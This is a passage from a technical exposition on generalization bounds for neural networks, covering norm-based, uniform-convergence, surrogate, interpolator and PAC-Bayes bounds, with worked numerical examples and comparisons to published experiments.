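Rad_S ≤ 2ᵈ × φ × √( ln(2D) / n ) × (largest feature value)

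The path norm has the advantage of not changing when weights are rescaled in ways that don't affect the predictions. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves φ unchanged.

The factor 2ᵈ is 1,024 for ten layers. In 2018 Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir reduced it to about √(2d ln 2) + 1, or 4.7 for ten layers. Their bound still contains the product of the weight matrices' Frobenius norms, where a matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They applied the peeling argument to exp(λZ) instead of Z, where Z is n times the best correlation with the random signs. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but outside the exponential. Taking the logarithm turns 2ᵈ into d ln 2, and with the best choice of λ the bound grows only with the square root of d ln 2.

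Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. Up to constants and logarithms, their bound is

R(h) ≤ R̂_γ(h, S) + XK/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n )

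where R̂_γ is the share of training examples with a margin below γ, X is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and

K = (s₁ × … × s_L) × ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum, over the units in the layer, of the distance between the unit's weight vector and a reference vector fixed in advance, which may be zero. The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite grid of networks. Later layers can magnify a rounding error in an early layer, and their spectral norms limit how much, so these norms determine how fine the grid has to be.

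*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound must divide the margin by the size of the weights. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a prediction, so scaling up the weights could make a bound that depended on the margin alone arbitrarily small.

The formula has no explicit factor for depth or width outside the logarithms, but both can affect K. Suppose a network has ten square layers of 1,000 units, with independent random weights, as at the start of training, and zero reference vectors. The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is then about 500 in each layer, and the second factor of K is about 15,800. For inputs of length 1, no margin can exceed √2 times the product of the spectral norms. Even if all 55,000 training examples reached that limit, the complexity term would be about 48.

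### Norm bounds on trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy calculated the path-norm bound while training a network with 600 hidden units on their MNIST task. For 55,000 images of 784 pixels, the complexity term is about 0.09 × φ/γ, where φ is the path norm and γ is the margin, so the bound can be below 1 only if the path norm is less than about 11 times the margin. The usual random starting weights already gave a vacuous bound, so they began with weights 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below 50%. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster.

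Dziugaite and Roy then added a penalty on the path norm. A penalty strong enough to keep the bound below 1 kept the training error from falling below about 20% or 30%, and the bound still guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. The reported bound is also too low, because they chose the best γ afterwards without correcting for that choice.

For deep networks, the values are much larger. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and compared several complexity measures. The measure derived from the spectral-norm bound was between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶, about a million times the VC dimension. The observed generalisation gaps were between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points.

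Norm bounds can still reflect differences between tasks. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with correct and with random labels. The raw margins were similar, but after division by K and the size of the inputs, the margins for correct labels were clearly larger. The product of the spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap until late in training, when the gap levelled off but the product kept growing. Dividing by the margin removed this growth. MNIST also appeared easier than CIFAR-10 in the normalised margins, as expected. They plotted the margin distributions but did not calculate a numerical bound.

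A solution with a larger norm can have a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST labels exactly with a kernel method, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

### Ranking networks by their complexity

A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still show which of two networks has the smaller gap. Lyle (2022) notes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that the failure of traditional analysis has encouraged more experimental work. In the best-known example, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying settings such as width, depth, batch size, learning rate and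 weight decay, and calculated more than 40 complexity measures for them.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" (Jiang et al.) mainly uses rank correlation to test how well complexity measures track the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. For each pair of networks, it checks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. Many norm-based measures did badly, and for some the correlation was negative, meaning that higher values went with better generalisation. The most promising measures came from PAC-Bayes theory and describe how far the weights can move before the training error rises.

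The VC dimension shows the same reversal in six residual networks that Li and Xu trained on CIFAR-10. Residual networks are deep networks with shortcuts that let the input of a block of layers bypass it. From the shallowest network to the deepest, the VC dimension grew about 40-fold, while the generalisation gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points. The network with the larger VC dimension also had the larger gap in only one of the 15 pairs, a rank correlation of −0.87.

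Averages over many networks can hide failures, so in a follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst performance across experimental settings. By that standard, no existing measure predicted the direction of a change in the generalisation gap better than a coin toss. Some did well on average, but each failed completely for some change to the training setup. A measure with a good average record could therefore mislead a company comparing two versions of a model.

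### Where the looseness comes from

Several separate steps in these theories make the bounds too large, and the examples so far give a rough estimate of how much most of them contribute.

| Source of looseness | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The bound covers every model in the class | 600-unit network on MNIST: a gap of 50 points for a network that memorises, 1.7 points for the trained one | 30 times |
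| The bound covers every distribution | Seldin's students after 100,000 draws: a finite-class bound of 0.139, a test error of 0.0034 | 40 times |
| Products of norms assume the worst alignment of layers | Nine hidden layers on MNIST: spectral-norm measure against VC dimension | 1,000,000 times |
| The proof loses a factor of 2 per layer | Ten layers: 1,024 before 2018, 4.7 after | 220 times |
| Symmetrisation doubles the complexity | 600-unit network: a complexity term of 0.97, a gap of 50 points for the memorising network | 2 times |

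The sizes come from different bounds, so multiplying them would be wrong. Better proofs have removed most of the loss per layer and could remove more of the constants. No proof can remove the first source of looseness while the bound must hold for the whole class, because the class includes the memorising network, which has a gap of 50 points.

The products of norms are large because they allow for an input that every layer stretches as much as it can. For such an input to exist, each layer's output would have to point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The products also grow exponentially with depth when the norms exceed 1. Ten layers with spectral norms of 2 give a factor of 1,024, and ten with spectral norms of 3 give 59,049.

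### Bounds from 2026

Recent work reduces some of these losses by measuring the trained network more closely. One idea uses the fact that shifting a whole class by a fixed function does not change its Rademacher complexity. Training often moves the weights only a short distance from their random starting values, so this distance can be much smaller than the size of the weights.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, apply this to networks with one hidden layer. If unit j has input weights wⱼ, starting weights wⱼ⁰ and output weight vⱼ, their version of the path norm is

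κ = |v₁| × |w₁ − w₁⁰| + … + |vₘ| × |wₘ − wₘ⁰|

A unit whose weights have not moved from their starting values contributes nothing. Because the output weights can also change, the bound has another term for the random features that the starting weights produce. For inputs of length 1, the part that involves κ is κ/√n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Earlier bounds based on how far the weights move from their starting values included a factor that grew with the width m. One contains a term of about √(m/n), which is about 4.5 for Lei and Xie's widest network, with 262,144 hidden units and 13,007 training images. Their bound depends on m only logarithmically, apart from a term for the starting weights, which does not grow with m under a standard initialisation. They also prove a lower bound on the complexity, which shows that the upper bound is close to the best possible for the class.

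They tested the bound on two-class problems, ones against sevens from MNIST and airplanes against cars from CIFAR-10, with widths from 64 units upwards. It stayed below 1 in every case, even when the network had about 268 million hidden weights. None of the earlier bounds in their comparison did so. The result improves on the vacuous bounds of 2017, but its scope is narrow. It covers networks with one hidden layer, and training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes, which helps keep the weights near their initial values. On a two-class problem, a bound between 0.5 and 1 also doesn't guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

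Li and Xu address the first entry in the table. They give each trained network its own complexity, so a network that memorises no longer raises the bound for one that does not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and under conditions on the trained features, the gap is at most

√( D / n ), where D = (d₀ + d₁) r₀ + … + (d_(L−1) + d_L) r_(L−1)

dᵢ is the width of layer i, and rᵢ is the effective rank of its features, roughly the number of directions in which its outputs vary appreciably across the training images. The full version of D is called the Riemannian dimension. In the widest MNIST network, a late layer with 4,096 units varies in only about 15 directions. The next weight matrix has 16.8 million entries but adds only (4,096 + 4,096) × 15, or about 123,000, to the sum.

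| Network | Measured gap | VC dimension | Riemannian dimension D | √(D/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 2.1 points | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 2.1 points | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 7.5 points | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁶ | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 5.8 points | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 7 |

The Riemannian dimension is up to a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension, and it falls as the networks grow. The values in the last column are still far above 1, so the bounds remain vacuous even before the constants are included. In the MNIST networks, the early layers keep the bounds large because their features hardly compress. By the simplified formula, the first three weight matrices account for more than 90% of D in the widest network.

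D is useful for ranking networks by their generalisation gap on one dataset but not on the other. For the six residual networks, its rank correlation with the gap is 0.73, compared with −0.87 for the VC dimension. For the seven MNIST networks it is 0.05, because D keeps falling while the gap fluctuates.

The calculation has two further limitations. Without extra assumptions, the theorem depends on features of the whole population, which nobody can observe. To compute D from the training sample alone, Li and Xu assume that the sample shows the same feature directions as the population, and they leave the proof as an open problem. Their experiments also treat the residual networks as fully connected.

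The 110-layer network would need about 2.6 million images, 52 times as many as in its training set, for √(D/n) to fall to 1. This assumes that D stays the same as images are added, but D depends on the trained weights, which change with every retraining.

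## Bounds that grow with the data, and the limits of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that in many of their experiments some weight-based bounds rose as the training set grew, while the test error fell. They then constructed learning problems in which uniform convergence gives an almost vacuous bound for a model with very low test error. Other researchers have since disputed how much this result rules out.

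### Norm bounds at different sample sizes

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. At most 1% of the training images therefore fall below the margin γ = 10 at any sample size, so almost all of the bound comes from its complexity term. They calculated this term for the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and for a similar bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. Both terms varied roughly as a power of the sample size n.

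| Quantity | Change with n | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | multiplied by 0.37 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | multiplied by 2.5 |
| Product of the spectral norms | about n | multiplied by 10 |
| Both bounds | at least n^0.68 | multiplied by 4.8 |

At these rates, doubling the data cuts the test error by about 26% and raises the bounds by about 60%. The VC bound, by contrast, falls as the sample grows, although it is vacuous.

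Measuring the weights from a different reference point would not help. Two networks that started from the same weights and trained on independent samples also ended up farther apart as n grew, so no single reference point is close to all the trained networks. The distance grew even between two runs on the same images in a different order. The bound still grew when γ was set to the median training margin, and this choice adds 0.5 to the bound because half of the training images fall below the margin.

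| Setting | Effect of ten times as much data on test error | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1, γ = 10 | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Same networks, γ = median margin | × 0.37 | × 3.0 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

With a batch size of 32, the bounds fall as the training set grows, but at about half the rate of the test error on a logarithmic scale. For a fixed sample of 16,384 images, smaller batches raised the bounds about a hundredfold while slightly lowering the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier, which moves the weights farther from their initial values.

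### Why the bounds can rise when complexity falls

For a fixed class, the expected Rademacher complexity never rises with n. The norm bounds apply to the class of networks whose norms are below some limit, which must be high enough to include the trained network. If the trained network's norms grow with n, the class must grow too.

With X and γ fixed, the complexity term of the margin bound for linear classifiers, 2BX/(γ√n), shrinks as data accumulate only if B, the limit on the length of the weights, grows more slowly than √n. If BX/γ = 10 at 10,000 examples, the term is 0.200. At 100,000 examples, it falls to 0.063 if B is unchanged, stays at 0.200 if B grows as √n, and rises to 0.96 if B grows as n^1.18. The last rate matches the experiment, where the bounds grew as n^0.68 even after division by √n.

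Fixing the class at the start would make the bound decline again, but only by raising its early values. A company that expects its data to grow tenfold could use the final norm limit from the beginning. At the measured rates, the first bound would then be about 15 times as high as before, and the last one would be the same.

### A class of accurate models with a nearly vacuous bound

A smaller class might give a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter took this idea to its limit by keeping only the models that the training algorithm returns on typical samples. They constructed a problem in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

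Each input in their example has two parts. The first part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is noise: D independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, in the direction that raises y times the score. Its final weights are

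w₁ = 2nu

w₂ = the sum over the training examples of y × noise

The weights w₁ point in the right direction, and w₂ adds up noise from the sample. For a new example, w₁ contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The example's noise is almost perpendicular to w₂ and makes a random contribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is 1.6 for n = 10,000 and D = 4 million. The classifier makes a mistake only if this noise outweighs the signal of 4, or 2.5 standard deviations, so the test error is about 0.6%.

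On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the margin. The margin is therefore about 4 + 32 = 36, and the training error is zero. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the rest unchanged, the noise subtracts 32 instead. The margin becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every modified example wrong.

The proof uses the reversed sample as follows.

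1. To state a bound with failure probability δ, choose any collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. The class contains the models that the algorithm returns on samples in the collection. The bound must cover the largest difference between training error and test error, in either direction, for every model in the class on every sample in the collection.
2. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so a reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. With δ = 0.05, at least 90% of samples therefore lie in the collection together with their reversed versions.
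3. Take one such sample S and call its reversed version S′. The model trained on S has a test error of 0.6% and an error of 100% on S′.
4. The bound must therefore be at least 0.994.

Leaving out each model's one bad sample would be enough, but that sample differs from model to model, and the bound may ignore only a single collection of samples, of total probability δ, for all models together. Letting the bound take a separate value for each model does not help, because nearly every model's bad sample is still among those the bound must cover.

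The margin bound fails here for the same reason as on MNIST. The weight vector has length 6√n, which cancels the √n in the bound's denominator. With inputs of length about 5.7 and γ = 36, the complexity term is about 1.9 at every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a neural network on a less artificial problem, classifying points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new sample is as probable as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the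 training points. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified the moved points correctly, so this argument against uniform convergence did not apply.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. Every model in the restricted class has a test error of about 0.6%, so its test error can exceed its training error by at most that much. The 99.4 points come from the opposite case, in which an accurate model has a high error on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a guarantee of good accuracy only has to show that bad models are unlikely to do well on the training data, so it does not need to rule this case out.

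Nagarajan and Kolter reply that the existing techniques control both directions and are hard to make one-sided. With Rademacher complexity, the symmetrisation argument works equally well with training and test error exchanged, so the complexity term is also at least the mean of the largest amount by which training error exceeds test error. In the example above, that mean is at least 0.94. Standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a statement about a single network have a similar problem. For one of them, the bound in the linear example cannot fall below about 0.22, even when the test error is negligible.

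The paper also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The theorem uses a different distribution for each sample size, because u gets shorter and D gets larger as n grows. This matters for accumulating data, where the distribution stays the same. The table keeps u and D at their values for n = 10,000 as the sample grows.

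| Examples n | Test error | Error on the reversed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 100% |
| 40,000 | practically 0 | 100% |
| 80,000 | practically 0 | 50% |
| 160,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The signal from w₁ grows in proportion to n, while an example's own noise always contributes 32. By 160,000 examples the signal outweighs the reversed noise, so the reversed sample no longer gives a lower limit on the bound, although the classifier still has 25 times as many weights as examples. For one fixed distribution, the failure in this example therefore lasts over a range of sample sizes and then ends.

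Some later summaries overstate the scope of the result. In their survey, Leroux and colleagues write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. The memorisation argument comes from Zhang and colleagues, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's linear theorem uses a class in which every model has a low test error. Their proofs also cover only particular constructed problems. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings".

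### Bounding a substitute model

In the linear example, a classifier with w₂ set to zero has only a few weights and a perfect test record, so uniform convergence works well for it. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this observation into a general method. They introduce a substitute model g, which they call a surrogate, and split the generalisation gap of the trained model h into three parts:

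R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(h)]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, which is the gap between the test and training errors of the substitute g. Other arguments must show that h and g have similar test errors, and that g does not fit the training data much worse than h.

One of their examples uses inputs of 40 random bits, labelled by whether more than half of the bits are ones. For each training input, the learner mislabels the input with all 40 bits flipped, unless that input is also in the sample. It classifies every other input correctly. With 10,000 examples, its test error is at most 10,000/2⁴⁰, or about one in a hundred million. But the sample with every input flipped is as probable as the original, so a two-sided uniform bound is again almost 1.

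The substitute discards the first k bits of each training input, redraws them at random and averages the resulting predictions. It rarely errs on the flipped sample because it no longer contains exact copies of the flipped inputs. The resulting bound on the expected gap of the original learner is 0.071 for k = 20 and 0.00005 for k = 30. If k = 40, all the bits are discarded, so the substitute does not depend on the sample inputs and the decomposition becomes a tautology. The useful values of k lie between 0, which gives the original learner, and 40.

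Their second example is linear regression with more features than examples. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits every training label, including the noise. The substitute is the shortest weight vector that fits the same examples with the noise removed from the labels. Negrea and colleagues prove that no class likely to contain the trained model has a small two-sided gap, while the class of substitutes does, under suitable conditions on the features. They use this to show that the expected test error approaches the noise level, the lowest possible value. Nobody can calculate this substitute from real data, because that requires the noise-free labels. The method can therefore explain why a learner works when the distribution is known, but the company cannot use it to compute a bound for its own classifier.

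### Restricting the class to models that fit the data exactly

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies the same regression problem and keeps the trained model. It restricts the uniform bound to interpolators, models with zero training error, just as the faster PAC rate covers only models without training errors. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the model trained on S fails on S′, so a bound restricted to interpolators would not cover that model on S′.

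Their setting has normally distributed inputs, and labels equal to a linear function w* · x plus noise of variance σ². The loss is the squared error. Let T be the mean squared length of an input. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits all n training labels exactly satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + c) × B²T/n

where c shrinks to zero as n grows. To use this, we need to know how long the weights must be to fit the noise. Koehler and colleagues show that, if the input has a very large number of weak directions, the shortest interpolator has length at most about |w*| + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives

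R ≤ about (σ + |w*|√(T/n))²

When T/n is small, the right-hand side approaches σ², the error of the best possible predictor. The length of the weights grows with √n in this problem too, so the bound B²T/n stops falling, but it levels off at the correct value, σ², because the leading factor tends to 1. If the factor were 2, the bound would level off at 2σ² and could not show that the test error approaches the noise level.

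In one illustrated case, a single strong direction determines the label, σ² and |w*|² are both 0.5, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the weak directions have a total variance of 2, a more precise form of the result, in which T counts only those directions, gives a bound of about 0.605 at n = 200, before corrections. The corrections are substantial because the theorem allows a constant as large as 66. With that constant and δ = 0.05, the theorem does not apply until n reaches about 32,000, and there the corrections would double the bound.

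The result also covers other interpolators. The bound for a weight vector 10% longer than the shortest one is only 21% higher, so an optimiser that stops near the shortest solution still has a guarantee. Koehler and colleagues cite this as a reason to believe that these models are accurate because their weights are short. Their proof requires normally distributed inputs, and whether the bound holds more widely is an open question. The proof also requires the number of weak directions to be much larger than n, so in a fixed problem with finitely many features it covers only a limited range of sample sizes.

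### Bounds that depend only on the trained model

Bartlett and Long prove a negative result for the same learner, the shortest interpolating weight vector. The result covers every bound on the excess risk that depends only on the trained model, the sample size and δ, is valid for a broad set of distributions, and does not get much worse when the sample grows by a factor of up to two. Any such bound stays above a positive constant at least half of the time, for most sample sizes, on some ordinary normally distributed problems where the true excess risk shrinks as 1/√n.

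The proof compares two situations that produce the same trained models.

1. In the first, inputs come from a continuous normal distribution. New inputs never coincide with training inputs, and fitting the noise does little harm.
2. In the second, the world contains only 2n possible inputs, each equally likely. A sample of about 1.39n draws includes about n different inputs, and about 35% of the possible inputs appear exactly once. For each of these the model has memorised a single noisy label, so its excess squared error there equals the noise variance. This makes the excess risk at least about 0.35σ².
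3. When an input appears several times, the shortest interpolator depends only on the average of its labels. After this averaging, the sample from the second situation has the same distribution as a sample of about n examples from the first, with correspondingly averaged labels.

A bound that depends only on the model has the same value for both, so it must be large enough for the second and is therefore too large for the first.

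A bound that uses the training data could distinguish the two situations, since about 28% of the draws in the second are repeats. Koehler and colleagues explain that their positive result does not contradict this theorem, because their bound uses the zero training error and limits the generalisation gap, whereas Bartlett and Long consider the excess risk. Koehler and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs, which excludes the second situation. Bartlett and Long, like Nagarajan and Kolter, change the distribution as n grows, so their theorem does not describe one fixed problem with accumulating data.

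### No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the test error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They first consider bounds that may use the training set, the trained model and the hypothesis class, but not the algorithm or the distribution. No such bound is uniformly tight if the class has a large VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples.

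For example, an analyst might receive 10,000 draws from Seldin's 20,000 students, along with an assignment of even and odd birth dates that fits them, and have to estimate the assignment's test error. If the learner always returns this assignment when it fits, and the assignment is correct for every student, the test error is 0. If the learner picked at random among all the assignments that fit, the expected test error is 0.30. The analyst sees the same information in both cases, so any estimate will be wrong by about 0.15 or more in at least one of them. The theorem's general value for this estimation error is (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 when n = d/2. It applies to a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, not just a few unusual ones.

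The same distributions work for every sample size n up to d/2, so this result fits accumulating data better than the earlier ones do. For a large network, n can take a long time to reach that limit. If the VC dimension of the 600-unit MNIST network is at least its 471,000 parameters, the theorem covers samples of up to about 235,000 examples, which would take the company nearly two years to label.

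Knowing the algorithm sometimes helps. If the learner always returns the same assignment, for example, its training error is a good estimate of its test error, by Hoeffding's inequality. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns some part of the class well, and samples from that part often look like samples from the rest, then no bound for this algorithm is tight for every distribution.

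Gastpar and colleagues give an example in which inputs have d digits, each from 0 to 10, and labels are a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the learned rule has a test error of either 0 or about 0.91. The algorithm returns a rule from a certain subset whenever one fits the sample. With fewer than d examples, a rule in the subset often fits even if the true rule lies outside it. They show that no estimate comes within 0.45 of the test error more than about 60% of the time, even if the analyst knows the algorithm completely, while guessing 0 or 0.91 by coin toss succeeds 50% of the time.

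These theorems do not apply to a held-out test, because it uses examples that the algorithm did not train on. Gastpar and colleagues accept that such a test always provides a bound, but argue that it measures one model after training and gives little insight into why the algorithm works. They also acknowledge that other researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, because they can check whether a bound is tight in a given application.

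They argue that a bound for overparameterised models should name the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off. In 2024 the same group examined the second option and linked it to stability, which means that small changes in the training set have little effect on the result. Sufficiently stable algorithms have tight bounds, but algorithms that are unstable because they prefer certain rules do not.

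## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds that fall below the trivial value

If a bound allows the same gap between training error and true error for every network in a class, that gap must be large enough to cover a network that memorises its training labels. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds also hold for all models at once, but they allow a smaller gap for models that are simple by a standard fixed before the data arrive. Such bounds have certified error rates well below 100% for neural networks, though usually for an altered version of the network that people want to use.

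### A union bound with unequal weights

The union bound for a finite class splits the failure probability δ equally among the models, but an unequal split is just as valid. Before drawing the sample, give each model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let the bound for h fail with probability δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality,

P( R(h) − R̂(h, S) ≥ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) ) ≤ δP(h)

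These probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h, S) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the finite-class bound.

A code that describes each model as a string of bits gives a convenient set of weights. If no codeword is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all models is at most 1, where |h| is the length of the codeword for h. The weight P(h) can then be 2^(−|h|), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.693 × |h|. The bound with these weights is called a compression bound. The company can use any such code, provided it chooses the code before seeing the sample.

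With 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, a classifier with a million 32-bit parameters has an allowance of 33. If the same classifier compresses to 1,000 bits, its allowance is 0.19. The bound drops below 1 only if the classifier's description is shorter than about 28,900 bits, or 2.9 bits per training message.

A network that memorises n random yes/no labels usually needs a description of about n bits, because most such lists have no description much shorter than that. Its allowance is then at least √(0.693/2), or 0.59, which is more than its generalisation gap of 0.5. Having this network in the class does not change the allowance of a model with a short description.

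*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies this idea to a hate speech classifier that consists of a fixed language model and a prompt. The learner chooses only the wording of the prompt. Each prompt's weight is the probability that a language model assigns to its text after a short introduction that mentions hate speech. "Is this hate speech?" has a weight of about 1 in 37 million, which corresponds to a description length of 17.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its error is 13.1% on up to 160 training examples and 11.2% on test data, and the bound on its true error is 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search that optimised only training accuracy produced a much longer prompt with a training error of 8.7%. That prompt has a description length of 83 nats, and its bound for 160 examples is 95.3%.

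### Priors, posteriors and divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument from single models to probability distributions over models. The company fixes the prior P before seeing the sample. Training produces the posterior Q, which may depend on the sample in any way. Despite the names, Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule. To classify a message, the company draws a model at random from Q. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the average test and training errors of models drawn from Q.

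The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over models h drawn from Q

which is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged and grows as Q concentrates on models that were unlikely under P. David McAllester published the first bounds of this type in the late 1990s. Most recent work uses a version by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, which Andreas Maurer improved in 2004. As García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state it, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

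kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) compares two error rates. The certified error is the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, and a computer can find it numerically. Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(q − p)², a simpler but looser form is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The proof has four steps.

1. For one model fixed in advance, the training error rarely strays far from the test error. Maurer showed that the mean of exp(n × kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) is at most 2√n once n is at least 8.
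2. Average this exponential over models drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the average also has a mean of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any function f of the model and any distribution Q, the mean of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(f) under P. Taking f = n × kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) turns the single statement about the prior into a statement about every posterior.
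4. The function kl is convex, so kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the mean of kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) under Q. Dividing by n gives the bound.

If Q puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the compression bound with a small extra term. For neural networks, researchers usually choose normal distributions. Suppose the prior P is centred on the random starting weights and the posterior Q on the trained weights, both with independent noise of standard deviation σ on each weight. The divergence is then the squared distance between the starting and trained weights, divided by 2σ². In a network with 471,000 weights that each move by 0.15σ, it is about 5,300 nats, or 0.011 nats per weight.

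A larger σ reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the trained weights, which raises the training error. The bound is therefore best for networks whose errors barely change when their weights do. Some of the best measures in the ranking experiments of Jiang and colleagues also captured this tolerance to changes in the weights.

### Certified errors for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy used this method in 2017 to obtain a bound below 1 for networks with far more weights than training images. They trained a network in the usual way on a two-class version of MNIST, then searched for a distribution of weights around the trained ones that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound, with a prior centred on the random starting weights. For the network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 nats, compared with an upper bound of 26 million on its VC dimension. When they trained the same architecture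 on random labels, the divergence was about 201,000 nats and the bound was vacuous.

The guarantee covers only a randomised classifier, which draws new weights for each image. García-Pérez and colleagues train their networks directly on the bound, starting from the prior. They prove tighter approximations to the certified error, which help the optimiser better balance training error and divergence. The table compares the results. Its last column is for a single network with fixed weights, which the bound does not cover.

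| Source and task | Certified error | Test error of the randomised classifier | Test error of the single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, MNIST in two classes | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, MNIST in ten classes | 33.5% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | not given (training error at most 58.7%) | not given |

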